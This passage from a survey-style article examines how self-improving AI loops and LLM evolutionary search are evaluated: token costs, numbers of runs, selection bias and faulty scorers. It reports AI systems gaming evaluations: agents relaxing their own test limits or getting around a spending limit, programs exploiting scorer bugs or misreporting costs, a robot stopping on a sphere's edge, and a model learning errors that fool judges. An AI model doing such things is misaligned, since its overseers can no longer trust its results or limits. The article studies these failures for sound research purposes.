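|---|---|---|
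| Heilbronn | 1.31 to 1.33 | 1.23 to 1.28 |
| Cloudcast | 1.02 to 1.06 | 0.99 to 1.05 |
| Circle packing | 1.02 to 1.04 | 1.01 to 1.04 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03 to 1.04 | 1.02 to 1.04 |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At equal tokens, evolution leads by 5% or less in 11 of the 15 pairs and is slightly behind in one. In the other three, all on Heilbronn, it leads by 23 to 28%.

Changing the unit affected these scores surprisingly little. At equal proposals, 11 of the 15 pairs were already within 5%, and the average lead fell only from about 9% to 7%. The extra samples did little because sampling had almost stopped improving. The last doubling of samples added nothing on circle packing and less than 4% on every other task. The study is strong evidence that equal proposals mean unequal computing costs, but weaker evidence that this inequality explains evolution's reported successes.

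A lead of a few percent can be large. On circle packing, the best result from independent sampling in Gideoni and colleagues' experiments was about 0.15% below AlphaEvolve's, so a 4% lead is very large by that standard.

Oved and colleagues also point out that the comparison window favors sampling. They had a limited number of independent samples, so each comparison stops at 28 to 48 million tokens and covers only about a fifth of the evolutionary data. Evolution was still improving at that point, so a longer comparison would probably show larger leads for evolution.

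The results also depend on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolution again had a clear lead on Heilbronn and a small one on circle packing. On the three systems tasks, evolution's average lead at equal tokens was 30% with Gemini 2.5 Flash but only about 2% with GPT-5 mini on the same nine pairs.

### From tokens to dollars

With equal token budgets, independent sampling can spend more money than evolution. Model providers usually charge more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads, and much of evolution's extra token use comes from reading long prompts.

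Suppose an output token costs eight times as much as an input token. A proposal with 20,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens then costs as much as 44,000 input tokens. A sample with 1,500 input tokens and 3,500 output tokens costs as much as 29,500 input tokens. The proposal uses 4.6 times as many tokens as the sample but costs only 1.5 times as much.

These token counts are invented, but the IBM data show a similar pattern. Reasoning tokens, which providers normally bill as written tokens, made up 24 to 47% of an independent sample but only about 8 to 14% of an average proposal. Oved and colleagues prefer tokens to dollars because prices change, and suggest that readers multiply token counts by the current rate. This conversion works only if a paper reports read and written tokens separately.

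The number of proposals a dollar buys varies even for a single system. ShinkaEvolve made 25 to 40 proposals per dollar in Gideoni and colleagues' experiments on mathematical problems, but about 12.5 in its developers' own circle-packing run.

### Many short runs or a few long ones

A budget of 800 proposals could pay for four runs of 200 iterations or 40 runs of 20. In the September study, Oved and colleagues examined how this choice affects the result. If f(xᵢ,ₛ) is the score of the program that seed i produces at iteration s, the running best of that seed after t iterations is

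Mᵢ(t) = max of f(xᵢ,₁), f(xᵢ,₂), …, f(xᵢ,ₜ).

The best of k seeds is

Bₖ(t) = max of M₁(t), M₂(t), …, Mₖ(t),

and the budget is k × t proposals.

They arranged the results in a grid, with 1 to 40 seeds along one side and 1 to 200 iterations along the other. Each cell contains the average of Bₖ(t) over every way of choosing k of the 40 seeds. The formula for tuning curves gives this average directly, so filling in the grid required no new runs. Cells with the same k × t use the same number of proposals but different numbers of seeds and iterations.

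The strategies can rank differently in different parts of the grid. On Cloudcast, their ranking changed completely between one seed and forty, with 200 iterations each. The scores below are multiplied by 1,000, and higher is better.

| Strategy | 1 seed | Rank | 40 seeds | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1 | 1.59 | 2 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 2 | 1.52 | 3 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 3 | 1.82 | 1 |

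A typical EvoX run did worst, but the best of its 40 runs beat everything else. The better choice depends on how many runs someone can do, as it does when tuning curves cross.

However, the score for 40 seeds depends on a single program. In October, the team found that the program with EvoX's top Cloudcast score had misreported its costs. With that program removed, EvoX and AdaEvolve tied in the equal-token comparison, so the reversal may be partly due to a faulty scorer. Heilbronn is a more reliable example because its scorer checks the output properly. AdaEvolve led there with one seed (0.0304 against 0.0296 for EvoX), and EvoX led by less than 1% with 40 (0.0352 against 0.0350).

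The best way to split the budget between seeds and iterations also varied by strategy. With about 800 proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with four seeds of 196 iterations and OpenEvolve with 36 seeds of 22. The split made little difference for EvoX, though, which scored 26.254 with one seed and 26.256 with forty.

Two splits with the same number of proposals can also differ in tokens and running time. Prompts get longer as a run goes on, so many short runs should use fewer tokens than a few long ones. They can also finish sooner, because runs can happen in parallel while each iteration within a run has to wait for the previous one. With enough machines, 40 runs of 20 iterations would take about a tenth as long as four runs of 200.

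### Three costs of a self-improving system

Equal search budgets make a comparison between two loops fairer, but a user also has to decide whether to run a loop at all. That decision involves three costs:

- **Running the final system** on each new task.
- **Running the loop** that proposes and writes the changes.
- **Everything**, including failed candidates, tests, abandoned runs and human repairs.

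The second cost can be a small part of the third. For their hyperagents, Zhang and colleagues estimate that 100 rounds of self-modification use 33 million tokens. Testing the agents on paper reviewing and robotics adds 0.506 million tokens per round, so the total is

33 + 100 × 0.506 = 83.6 million tokens.

The difference is even greater in SIFT. Writing a new version of the agent costs about $0.12, comparing it with ten earlier versions costs $0.44, and testing it on 50 programming tasks costs $6.00. Counting only the writing would leave out 98% of the cost of a fully tested version.

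The cost of a loop can also grow faster than the number of rounds. *Learn Like Humans* (2026) lists the reported cost of a search on four benchmarks as about $300 for ADAS and $15 for Gödel Agent, another self-modifying system. Both systems put a growing history into their prompts, so later rounds cost more.

Human work is the hardest part to count, and papers rarely give it in hours or dollars. Fu and colleagues had to restrict which files SIFT could edit because it sometimes proposed changes that relaxed its own test limits, such as allowing more time. The total should also include abandoned runs, such as the RSIGym run that Meng and colleagues stopped when the agent got around its spending limit.

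### How many uses repay the loop?

Suppose a loop costs L dollars and lowers the cost of each task from c₀ to c₁. If the old and new systems are equally good, the loop has paid for itself after

n = L / (c₀ − c₁)

tasks.

In *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026), an agent rewrites its own code after reading records of its earlier attempts to do so, without seeing any benchmark scores. The search with DeepSeek models cost $4.03 and produced two agents. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Multilingual, one of them had a success rate of 73.3% and cost $0.0332 per task, compared with 68.3% and $0.0521 for the starting agent. The saving of $0.0189 per task would recover the cost of the search after about 210 tasks.

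But nobody could know which agent to use, or whether either was better, without testing them. The table therefore also counts the testing of the starting agent and both new ones, assuming one attempt per task. The last row adds an invented figure for human work.

| What the cost includes | Total cost | Tasks needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| The search | $4.03 | About 210 |
| Also tests on the 60 Multilingual tasks | $11.07 | About 590 |
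| Also tests on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.1 | $25.13 | About 1,330 |
| Also ten hours of an engineer's time at $100 an hour | $1,025.13 | About 54,000 |

Someone with 1,000 similar tasks would save money if the search were the only expense, but would lose money after paying for all the tests, even if there were no human work to pay for. The final agent is cheaper to run in every row, so comparing only running costs would always favor it.

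The saving can also be much smaller. With GPT models, the search cost $6.52, and the better of its two agents saved only $0.0005 per task on SWE-bench Verified. That agent would have to run about 13,000 tasks to recover the cost of the search alone.

Some improved systems cost more to run but solve more tasks. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, therefore compared the cost per correct answer. If accuracy rises from p₀ to p₁, the break-even point is where

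(L + n × c₁) / (n × p₁) = c₀ / p₀,

which gives

n = L / (c₀ × p₁/p₀ − c₁).

If accuracy doesn't rise by a larger factor than the running cost, the loop never recovers its own cost, however often people use the result.

El and colleagues tested agents that an ADAS-style search had designed for four sets of questions. The best version of the search paid for itself after about 15,000 questions on DROP (reading comprehension) and MMLU (general knowledge), but never on MGSM (mathematics) or GPQA. On MGSM, accuracy rose from 38.4% to 51.8%, but the new agent's higher running costs outweighed even that gain. The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the dollar amounts are out of date.

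Cost per correct answer can undervalue a better system, because an extra solved task may be worth far more than the few cents it costs to run. If each one is worth v dollars, the formula becomes

n = L / (c₀ − c₁ + v × (p₁ − p₀)).

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, one of Yang and colleagues' GPT agents raised the success rate from 43.8% to 55.1% and cost $0.0007 more per task. Judged by cost per solved task, the search pays for itself after about 1,400 tasks. If each extra success is worth $1, the search pays for itself after 58 tasks.

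The system also has to stay in use long enough to recover the cost of improving it. Fu and colleagues cite costs of more than $22,000 for running earlier self-improvement loops on SWE-bench. A $22,000 loop with a 30-point gain like the DGM's would pay for itself after about 73,000 tasks, assuming each extra success is worth $1 and running costs stay the same. Fu and colleagues had to replace the DGM's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in their experiments because it is no longer supported, and the gain may differ with a newer model.

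When a loop improves the improver, the tokens this takes can be spread over the later rounds of improvement. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent revised its own instructions for writing "skills", which are packages of advice and code for particular tasks. The revision used about as many tokens as writing eleven skills. Spread over the 83 skills in the experiment, this added about 13% (11/83) to the tokens used for each.

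The pass rate was 60.7% with the revised instructions and 55.9% with the original ones. To match the total budgets, the original version would have needed 13% more tokens per skill. With a limit of four candidates per skill, that is about half a candidate, so it probably wouldn't have closed the gap. But if there were only eleven skills to write, the self-improving version would use twice as many tokens per skill as the original. A fair baseline could then try eight candidates instead of four, which might matter a lot. On a group of tasks chosen because the search had already helped with them, Tao and colleagues found that the pass rate rose with each doubling of the number of candidates, from 47.5% with one to 82.5% with eight.

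## How many independent runs does a comparison need?

The number depends on how large the difference between two methods is compared with the variation between runs of the same method. A few loop runs of each can confirm a very large difference, but confirming a small one can take dozens. Few researchers run that many. By Chen and colleagues' count, 73% of the 90 RSI studies report a single loop run or don't say how many they used.

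### Four sources of randomness

| Source | What varies | What reduces its effect |
|---|---|---|
| The loop's path | Which changes the model proposes and which ones the loop keeps | More loop runs |
| The agent's behavior | What the same finished agent does on the same task | More attempts at each task |
| The choice of tasks | Whether the test happens to suit the agent | More tasks |
| The scoring | What score the same output gets | Scoring the output again |

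Even automated scoring can be random. In the transaction-scheduling task that Oved and colleagues used, the scorer draws a new random workload each time, so they retested the best program from each run.

An agent's behavior can vary even with a fixed seed. *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (2026) describes two consecutive versions of a workflow with byte-identical files, run on the same task with the same prompt and recorded seed. One finished the task and won all six comparisons with a fixed reference agent. The other kept checking the same log file until a safeguard stopped it, and lost all six.

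Luck can build up over a run, because later rounds start from whatever the earlier rounds kept. Srikanth and colleagues point out that one noisy grade can make a worse agent the starting point for every later rewrite. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in web agents that store memories of earlier tasks. Over three runs, adding memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases, by more than 50% in 11 of them. Three runs give only a rough idea of variation, but if memory made no difference and the cases were independent, 17 or more increases would happen only about 3% of the time.

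The number of runs needed also depends on the type of improvement. When Zhong and colleagues repeated their agent's work on scientific benchmarks, gains from ordinary engineering were similar each time. Gains on the power-grid benchmark varied far more because they depended on whether the agent found a new training objective.

Testing one finished agent many times reduces only some of this randomness. Suppose researchers complete R loop runs and test each final agent m times on the same tasks. If P is the variance between loop runs and E is the variance between tests of one agent, then

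variance of the average score = P/R + E/(R × m).

Increasing m shrinks only the second term. Suppose the standard deviation is 3 points between loop runs and 2 points between tests of the same agent. Someone who runs the loop once and tests the resulting agent 100 times would calculate a standard error of 0.2 points. That figure is correct for that one agent's score, but the standard error for the loop's average score is 3.0 points. Three loop runs with a single test each would reduce it to 2.1, and ten would reduce it to 1.1.

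### A real gain that did not repeat

*MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026), for example, presents a system that detects AI-made changes to medical scans, such as an added tumor. The model stays fixed. In each of 20 rounds, the system classifies 40 new labeled images, examines its mistakes, and writes notes and image-analysis tools for itself, which it keeps if they pass a check on separate images. Chen and Feng tried 49 configurations of this loop and reran two with new streams of images.

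| Configuration | Accuracy on 200 test images, by loop run | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 79.5% | 79.5% |
| Calibrated tools, fixed instructions | 87.0%, 76.5%, 74.5% | 79.3% |
| Several reflections merged before testing | 86.5%, 81.5% | 84.0% |

The system that scored 87.0%, the best single result in the study, really was better than the original. On 2,000 other images, it scored 85.4%, compared with 76.5% without self-improvement. But the next two runs of the same loop ended below the starting score. More testing of the first system could not have predicted this, because each run's outcome depended on which mistakes the system happened to learn from.

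Chen and Feng call the 4.5-point gain in the last row genuine, but two runs are weak evidence for that. The first run placed this configuration among the best of the 49, so that run's score was probably partly luck. The second run alone beat the original system by 2 points, or four images out of 200.

The word "seed" can hide this problem, since some researchers use it for repeated tests of one system. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four agents work together for 104 hours to post-train a small raw model. The resulting model scored 48.2 on a held-out set of tasks, about the same as the 47.9 scored by the developer's post-trained version. A seed in this paper is one complete evaluation of a model. The agents retested 23 of their best candidates, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. The average drop was 0.4 points and the largest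 was 1.1, so the first scores were slightly high by chance but not badly misleading.

Those retests give no information about whether a second campaign would do as well. The models submitted by the four agents all reached about the same level, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these are not independent repeats, because the agents had copied one another's methods and models. All four agents chose the same main dataset within the first hour, which suggests that a new team of the same agents might follow a similar path.

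Some loops do seem to give similar results when rerun. *RRSI* (2026), which presents a loop for rewriting harnesses, reports a second run of every search. The two runs differed by 1.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by at most 0.6 on each of the other eight sets of tasks. In both runs, every score was higher than the starting harness's. Two runs can't rule out an occasional failure, but here the path each search took seems to have mattered less than the choice of test tasks.

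### The sample-size calculation

For two methods with n loop runs each, a standard rule is

n ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between loop runs and δ is the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. The 16 is a rounded value of 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% when the methods are equally good. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ if there is one.

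The swap test of AIDE² had three runs on each side and ended at 0.780 and 0.782. The table shows how many such runs it would take to detect various differences, assuming their final grades have a standard deviation of 0.01 (not a published figure). Each run had 50 steps, which should take about four days, since the 100-step main run took eight. Srikanth and colleagues don't give a price per run, so the last column uses the roughly $11,800 that the *Athanor* campaign cost.

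| Difference to detect | Loop runs per method | Time for both methods, one run after another | Cost for both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 | 32 days | $94,000 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 128 days | $378,000 |
| 0.005 | 64 | 512 days | $1.5 million |
| 0.002 | 400 | 3,200 days | $9.4 million |

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. Running them in parallel would save time but not money. The rule slightly underestimates the number of runs when that number is small, so the first row should be about six runs.

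With three runs per method, a comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.03, which is as large as the final AIDE² agent's lead over the human-built agent. The swap test was therefore likely to be inconclusive unless one improver was much better than the other.

The number of runs needed depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation. Detecting a difference of 0.005 takes 64 runs per method if the standard deviation is 0.01, but 256 if it is 0.02. A small pilot study can't reliably tell these cases apart, because with three runs the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

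The number of runs a comparison needs depends on how much a loop's scores vary between runs and how small a difference the comparison must detect. The three runs of the calibrated MedForge-RSI configuration have a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so detecting a 5-point difference between two such configurations would take about 29 runs of each. The loop in *RRSI* may have a standard deviation of only about 0.4 points on most of its tasks, in which case about four runs of each method would be enough to detect a 1-point difference.

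### An older lesson from reinforcement learning

Researchers in reinforcement learning ran into the same problem earlier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the average results differed so much that the groups seemed to come from two different algorithms.

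Agarwal and colleagues found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that most published results were single numbers based on a few runs, partly because newer benchmarks required more computation per run. They recommended reporting confidence intervals and the probability that one method beats another, which are useful even with few runs, rather than requiring everyone to do hundreds.

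*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) corrects an earlier draft that relied on one training run of a computer-using agent. Across five seeds, the same training produced agents that showed the intended behavior between 0% and 86% of the time. With that much variation, a single-run comparison would get the sign of a typical reported gain wrong almost half the time. This was ordinary training, not a self-improvement loop, but many loops include this kind of training.

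### What a few runs can show

A confidence interval shows how uncertain the results of a small study are. The merged-reflection configuration in MedForge-RSI was run twice, and the usual 95% confidence interval for its mean is 84.0 ± 32 points, which extends past 100%. The data are consistent with a large gain, no gain, or a loss.

Three runs can still support a claim about a big difference. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) compares several self-improvement methods with three seeds each. On held-out software engineering tasks, one of these methods, Self-Harness, scored 45.4 ± 3.2 (± standard deviation), while the agent without self-improvement scored 31.5 ± 3.2. That gap is far too large to be explained by variation between runs.

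On a set of office-style tasks, the same paper gives these held-out scores:

| Method | Held-out score |
|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 38.0 ± 2.0 |
| ACE | 42.0 ± 2.0 |
| EvoSkill | 41.3 ± 1.2 |
| Self-Harness | 41.3 ± 3.1 |

ACE ranks first by only 0.7 points. With a standard deviation of 2 points, confirming a lead that small would take about 130 runs of each method. The scores of the agent without self-improvement varied as much as ACE's. Much of the variation therefore probably comes from testing the agents rather than from the self-improvement loops. If so, testing each agent more times would help and would take much less compute than running more loops.

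Another useful figure is the probability of improvement, the chance that a run of one method beats a run of another. Researchers can estimate it by comparing every run of method A with every run of method B:

probability of improvement = (wins for A + half the ties) / (runs of A × runs of B).

In MedForge-RSI, the two merged-reflection runs scored 86.5 and 81.5, and the three calibrated runs scored 87.0, 76.5 and 74.5. The merged-reflection run scored higher in four of the six possible pairings (67%). If the two configurations were equally good, a result at least this favorable to merged reflection would still happen 40% of the time.

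This measure also helps readers judge whether a small difference matters in practice. If each method's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, a method that is better by 0.005 on average wins about 64% of the time. Someone who runs the loop only once would get a worse result with the better method about one time in three.

Even a perfect record over three runs is limited evidence. If two equally good methods are run three times each, all three runs of one will beat all three runs of the other 10% of the time. With four runs each, this happens 3% of the time. If a loop produces a better agent in three runs out of three, its true success rate could still be as low as 37% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval).

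Pairing can make each run more informative. Researchers can give both methods the same set of starting systems, or the same streams of practice tasks, and compare the results pair by pair. If ρ is the correlation between the paired scores, the number of pairs needed is about

n ≈ 16 × σ² × (1 − ρ) / δ².

Pairing with ρ = 0.75 would reduce the 64 runs per method in the AIDE² example to 16. Pairing helps only if the shared conditions cause much of the variation, so it would do little if most of the variation came from the model's random choices during the run. It might have helped in MedForge-RSI, where the results depended on which images the system saw.

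Repeating only one of the two methods has limited value. *Dr. Free* (2026), about an agent that trains itself to answer questions by searching, compares three runs with a competing method's single published result. With the smaller model, the three runs averaged 0.371 against the competing method's 0.326, and all three scored higher. *Dr. Free* describes this as a robustness check, not a test of significance. That is fair, because the competing method's one run may have scored low by chance, and more runs of Dr. Free could not rule that out.

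When researchers have the budget for only one loop run, Chen and colleagues advise them to limit the claim to that run. They can still use a good held-out test to show that the loop produced a better agent that time. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), about programs that decide what a language model keeps in its working memory, limits its claim well. It calls the result of its one large search "suggestive only" and recommends at least three seeds for stronger claims.

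### Would more runs shut out smaller laboratories?

A strict rule about repeated runs could leave this research to the richest laboratories. Few universities could spend $1.5 million on one comparison. Even Srikanth and colleagues, who work at a well-funded company, call a conclusive version of their swap test "prohibitively costly". Oved and colleagues concede that their method, which uses many seeds, raises the financial barrier. A strict rule might also discourage people from publishing a promising system that they could run only once.

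One way to afford more runs is to use cheaper tasks and models. Chen and Feng ran all 49 of their configurations for less than the cost of fine-tuning their 8-billion-parameter detector once. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* used a small model, which made ten searches for each of seven configurations affordable. Another way is to stop runs earlier. In the *Athanor* campaign, the best score during development reached about 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000. The money spent on the full campaign would therefore pay for more than four campaigns that stopped at 60.

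A method that wins with a small model or a short run may not win with a large model or a long one. Smaller experiments can show how much a loop's results vary and whether its gains repeat at that scale, but claims about the most capable systems still need to be tested on those systems.

Shared logs avoid part of this problem. The runs in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* record the token counts of every model call and the score of every program, so researchers can calculate results for many budgets without new runs. If a large set of baseline runs is public, a newcomer has to run only the new method, and needs fewer runs of it because the baseline's average is already known precisely. In the AIDE² example, this would cut the number of new runs from 128 to about 32. However, the logs stay useful only while everyone keeps the same model, tasks and budget, and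 companies often withdraw models within a year or two.

The objection is convincing against a fixed rule, such as 64 runs for every paper, but much weaker against asking researchers to match their claims to the runs they have. Someone with one run can report one good agent, and someone with four runs of each method can report a large difference. Only a claim that one loop is slightly better than another needs dozens of runs, and a laboratory that can't afford them can leave that claim out.

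## How do reused tests and faulty scoring programs inflate reported gains?

A loop that tests many versions on the same tasks and keeps the best will usually show a gain, even if no version is really better than the first. Some versions score higher by luck, some because they fit those particular tasks, and some because of a mistake in the scoring program. Testing the final version on held-out tasks corrects for luck and most of the fitting, but not for scoring errors if the same faulty program or biased judge grades those tasks too.

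### A loop that cannot improve anything

Chen and colleagues describe a "null loop", in which every proposal is exactly as good as the starting system. Each measured score is the system's true ability plus random noise, and the loop accepts a proposal whenever it beats the best score so far. If the noise is independent each time, the second system tested has a 1/2 chance of being the best so far, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. With N proposals, the expected number of accepted changes is

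1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1).

This comes to 2.9 for 25 proposals, 4.2 for 99 and 6.5 for 1,000. The expected false gain is

σ × m(N + 1),

where σ is the standard deviation of the scoring noise and m is the average maximum from the tuning example. With 99 proposals, the false gain is 2.51σ. On a fair held-out test, the expected gain is zero.

The false gain can be large when the development set is small. Suppose there are 60 tasks and every system has a 50% chance of passing each one. Then σ is √(0.25/60), or about 6.5 percentage points, and the false gain is about 16 points. The loop's score would rise from about 50% to about 66% without any real improvement. This is an extreme case, because real agents pass some tasks every time and fail others every time. If only 20 of the 60 tasks had uncertain outcomes, each with a 50% chance of a pass, the false gain would be about 9 points. Averaging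 four attempts at each task would halve either figure.

A count of accepted changes is therefore weak evidence of progress. The three runs of AIDE², the system that rewrites a research agent, accepted 7, 2 and 4 changes. The average of 4.3 is almost exactly what a null loop with 99 proposals would produce, and a null loop would accept seven or more about 11% of the time. Selection alone could explain the 0.075 rise in the main run's grade if the noise in a single grade had a standard deviation of 0.03. Srikanth and colleagues averaged several attempts at each task, so the real noise may be smaller. They also point out that the rising grades are not meant to show that the agent is better on other tasks. The evidence for improvement on other tasks comes from the four held-out benchmarks.

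Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the final benchmark causes the same problem, because each extra checkpoint is another chance to get a high score by luck. By Chen and colleagues' count, 11 of the 90 RSI studies report the checkpoint that scored best on the benchmark used for evaluation.

A real loop can produce a smaller or larger false gain than the null loop. Versions tested on the same tasks often share the same errors, which reduces the false gain. If all their errors were identical, a null loop would accept nothing. But an agent that reads the logs of its failures can write fixes that work only on those tasks, which increases the false gain. Repeating the test on the same tasks would not remove this increase, because it isn't due to luck.

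Researchers can measure the effect of selection directly by running the loop with shuffled scores or with proposals that cannot help. Only 17 of the 90 studies include such a control.

### How much of a gain survives on new tasks

Chen and colleagues found 24 studies whose own results include development gains that carried over only partly, or not at all, to an outside test. This count can't be read as a failure rate because 64 of the 90 RSI studies don't report the paired scores needed to check. In six of the 24 studies, the problem affected a baseline, a rejected candidate or a variant of the method with a part removed.

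The electrocardiogram-interpreting system ECG-RSI, for example, lowered its error rate on the feedback set from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. But its gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank each round, from 13.1 points to 3.0 and then 0.4, and it did worse on three of them in the last round.

The gap can be harder to interpret when the outside test is a different kind of task. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, built on HGM's search method. Their system can compare one agent's attempts at two tasks, or two agents' attempts at the same task, before it edits an agent. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, it raised accuracy on about 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%. They then froze the harness and tested it on two other benchmarks:

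| Tasks | Starting harness | HGM's harness | Mendel Gödel Machine's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyglot, used in the search | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

Scores rose by 42.4 points on the search tasks, but by 10.0 and 13.3 points on other tasks. Overfitting may explain some of the difference, but so may the change from Polyglot's short exercises to repairs of real software projects.

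Luck can explain only a small part of the Polyglot gain. The run added 24 agents to the original one, and picking the best of 25 would inflate the score by only about 13 points even if every task were a coin toss. Liu and colleagues also report that a test on all 225 Polyglot tasks confirmed the result. With the stronger model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the same harness solved 96.9% of the full set, so it must have solved at least 95% of the tasks outside the search set. For HGM's harness, almost none of the gain carried over to the other two benchmarks. Each method had only one search, so another run might give a different result.

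*RRSI* helps separate two kinds of overfitting because it tests harnesses both on unused tasks from the same benchmark and on different benchmarks. The search used 120 legal tasks from the Harvey LAB benchmark, and another 40 were held out. The last column shows the average across three other benchmarks of professional work. All methods started from the same harness, used Claude Opus 4.8 and could test the same number of candidates.

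| Harness | Search tasks | Unused tasks, same benchmark | Other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 |
| Meta-Harness | 93.0 | 89.2 | 40.6 |
| TTHE | 91.1 | 88.5 | 38.0 |
| RRSI without its restrictions | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 |

RRSI restricts the search by allowing fewer edits per proposal as the run goes on and by using a critic to reject edits that mention particular tasks or answers. A change that makes the agent use more tokens must also raise the score enough to justify the extra tokens. Without these restrictions, the search score was higher, but the gain on other benchmarks fell from 3.9 points to 0.6. The unrestricted harness also used 3.80 million tokens per attempt instead of 2.42 million, so some of its higher search score may have come from extra computation.

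The 40 unused legal tasks would not have revealed this difference, because all four evolved harnesses in the table improved on them by similar amounts, from 1.6 to 2.3 points. Their changes helped with new legal tasks but, except for RRSI's, did little for other work. Held-out tasks from the same benchmark are enough to support a claim about that benchmark, but a claim of general improvement needs tests on other kinds of tasks.

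### Scoring programs that accept bad work

Repeating a test can expose a lucky score, but not a scoring program that consistently accepts bad work. The transaction-scheduling task in the two IBM studies had this problem. A program receives three workloads of 100 database transactions and must order the transactions in each so that they finish quickly. The scorer checked that each schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained, but not that it contained every transaction in the workload.

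Oved and colleagues found that AdaEvolve's best program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each workload. Because a nearly empty schedule finishes quickly, the program scored 21,277, while the best complete schedules scored about 4,400. OpenEvolve's best program was less obviously incomplete, since it scheduled every transaction in two workloads and left out about 45 in the third.

*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* reports that AdaEvolve at first seemed to beat independent sampling by a factor of 5.06. Excluding incomplete schedules cut AdaEvolve's lead to 2% and OpenEvolve's from 14% to 2%. EvoX kept its 4% lead because its best programs had scheduled everything, so it moved from last of the three strategies to slightly ahead of the other two.

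Larger searches are more likely to find such faults. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs ended with a one-transaction program, so a single run would have had a 5% chance of producing one, while a study that reports the best of all 40 runs is certain to include one. Evolution can also spread programs that exploit the fault, because it builds on high-scoring programs. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all relied on it.

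The team found faults in three of the five scorers. The third column gives the number of runs whose best program benefited from the fault, out of those the team could check.

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs affected | Effect on the comparison with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | 3 of 300 transactions scheduled | 3 of 120 | AdaEvolve's ratio fell from 5.06 to 1.02 |
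| Cloudcast | A plan that delivered no data | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1% |
| Cloudcast | A plan that misreported its price | 2 of 113 | EvoX's ratio fell from 1.08 to 1.05 |
| PRISM | A server that answered 2% of requests | 22 of 120 | None, because the team had already excluded these programs |
| Circle packing and Heilbronn | Nothing invalid | 0 of 120 on each | None |

Checking every program by running it again would have taken 200 checks per run, but the team needed to check only those that would have become the best in their run, which was about six. Recording how much of the task each program completed would have made most of these checks unnecessary.

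Rerunning a program doesn't reveal every fault. The misleading Cloudcast plans supplied their own price data, and the scorer calculated the same low cost each time. The team caught them only by comparing the plans' data with the network the task had provided.

More tests don't necessarily help either. Chen and colleagues describe a robotics loop that accepted new skills only after they passed replays, trials in fresh scenes and a held-out task. The scorer counted a movement as successful if the robot reached the edge of a sphere around the target, and the agent learned to stop exactly on that edge. After 123 rounds, the robot had never completed the task it was supposed to learn.

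### When the final grader shares the judge's mistakes

A language-model judge can have the same problem as a faulty scoring program, but its mistakes are harder to find. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen model on its own judgments of grade-school mathematics answers. The model answered a question several times, judged each answer without seeing the correct one, and learned to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou measured its real accuracy with a hidden answer key that was not used in training.

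On 1,319 test questions, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. Three training runs gave similar results. Anyone grading a held-out test with this judge would have concluded the model was right 94% of the time. As a control, Zhou repeated the training, rewarding correct answers instead of the judge's approval. The pass rate then barely changed and accuracy rose slightly, so the earlier rise came from rewarding the judge's approval.

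Judges from other companies accepted many of the same mistakes. Google's Gemma-3-12B accepted 92% of the trained model's wrong answers, up from 76% before training, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57%, up from 48%. A panel that passed an answer only if the Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all accepted it still passed 55% of the wrong ones. The training had apparently taught the model to make mistakes that look right to judges in general.

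The size of the problem depends on how often the model is wrong:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × share of wrong answers accepted − accuracy × share of right answers rejected.

The gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy. Zhou made the model answer without working through the problem, which kept its accuracy low and left room for a large gap. When the model could reason step by step, its starting accuracy was about 84% and the gap was only 0.09. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the model started at 89% and the judge slightly underestimated its accuracy. The large gap is therefore a warning about tasks that a system usually gets wrong, which are often the ones researchers most want a self-improving system to learn.

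Changing how the judge works helped more than adding judges. The judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when Zhou told it to work out the answer again with the proposed one in view. It accepted 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer before seeing the proposed one. The second method requires a judge that can solve the problem and a task with one checkable answer. It would be hard to apply to research papers or open-ended designs, where language-model judges are most common.

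### A stricter rule for accepting changes

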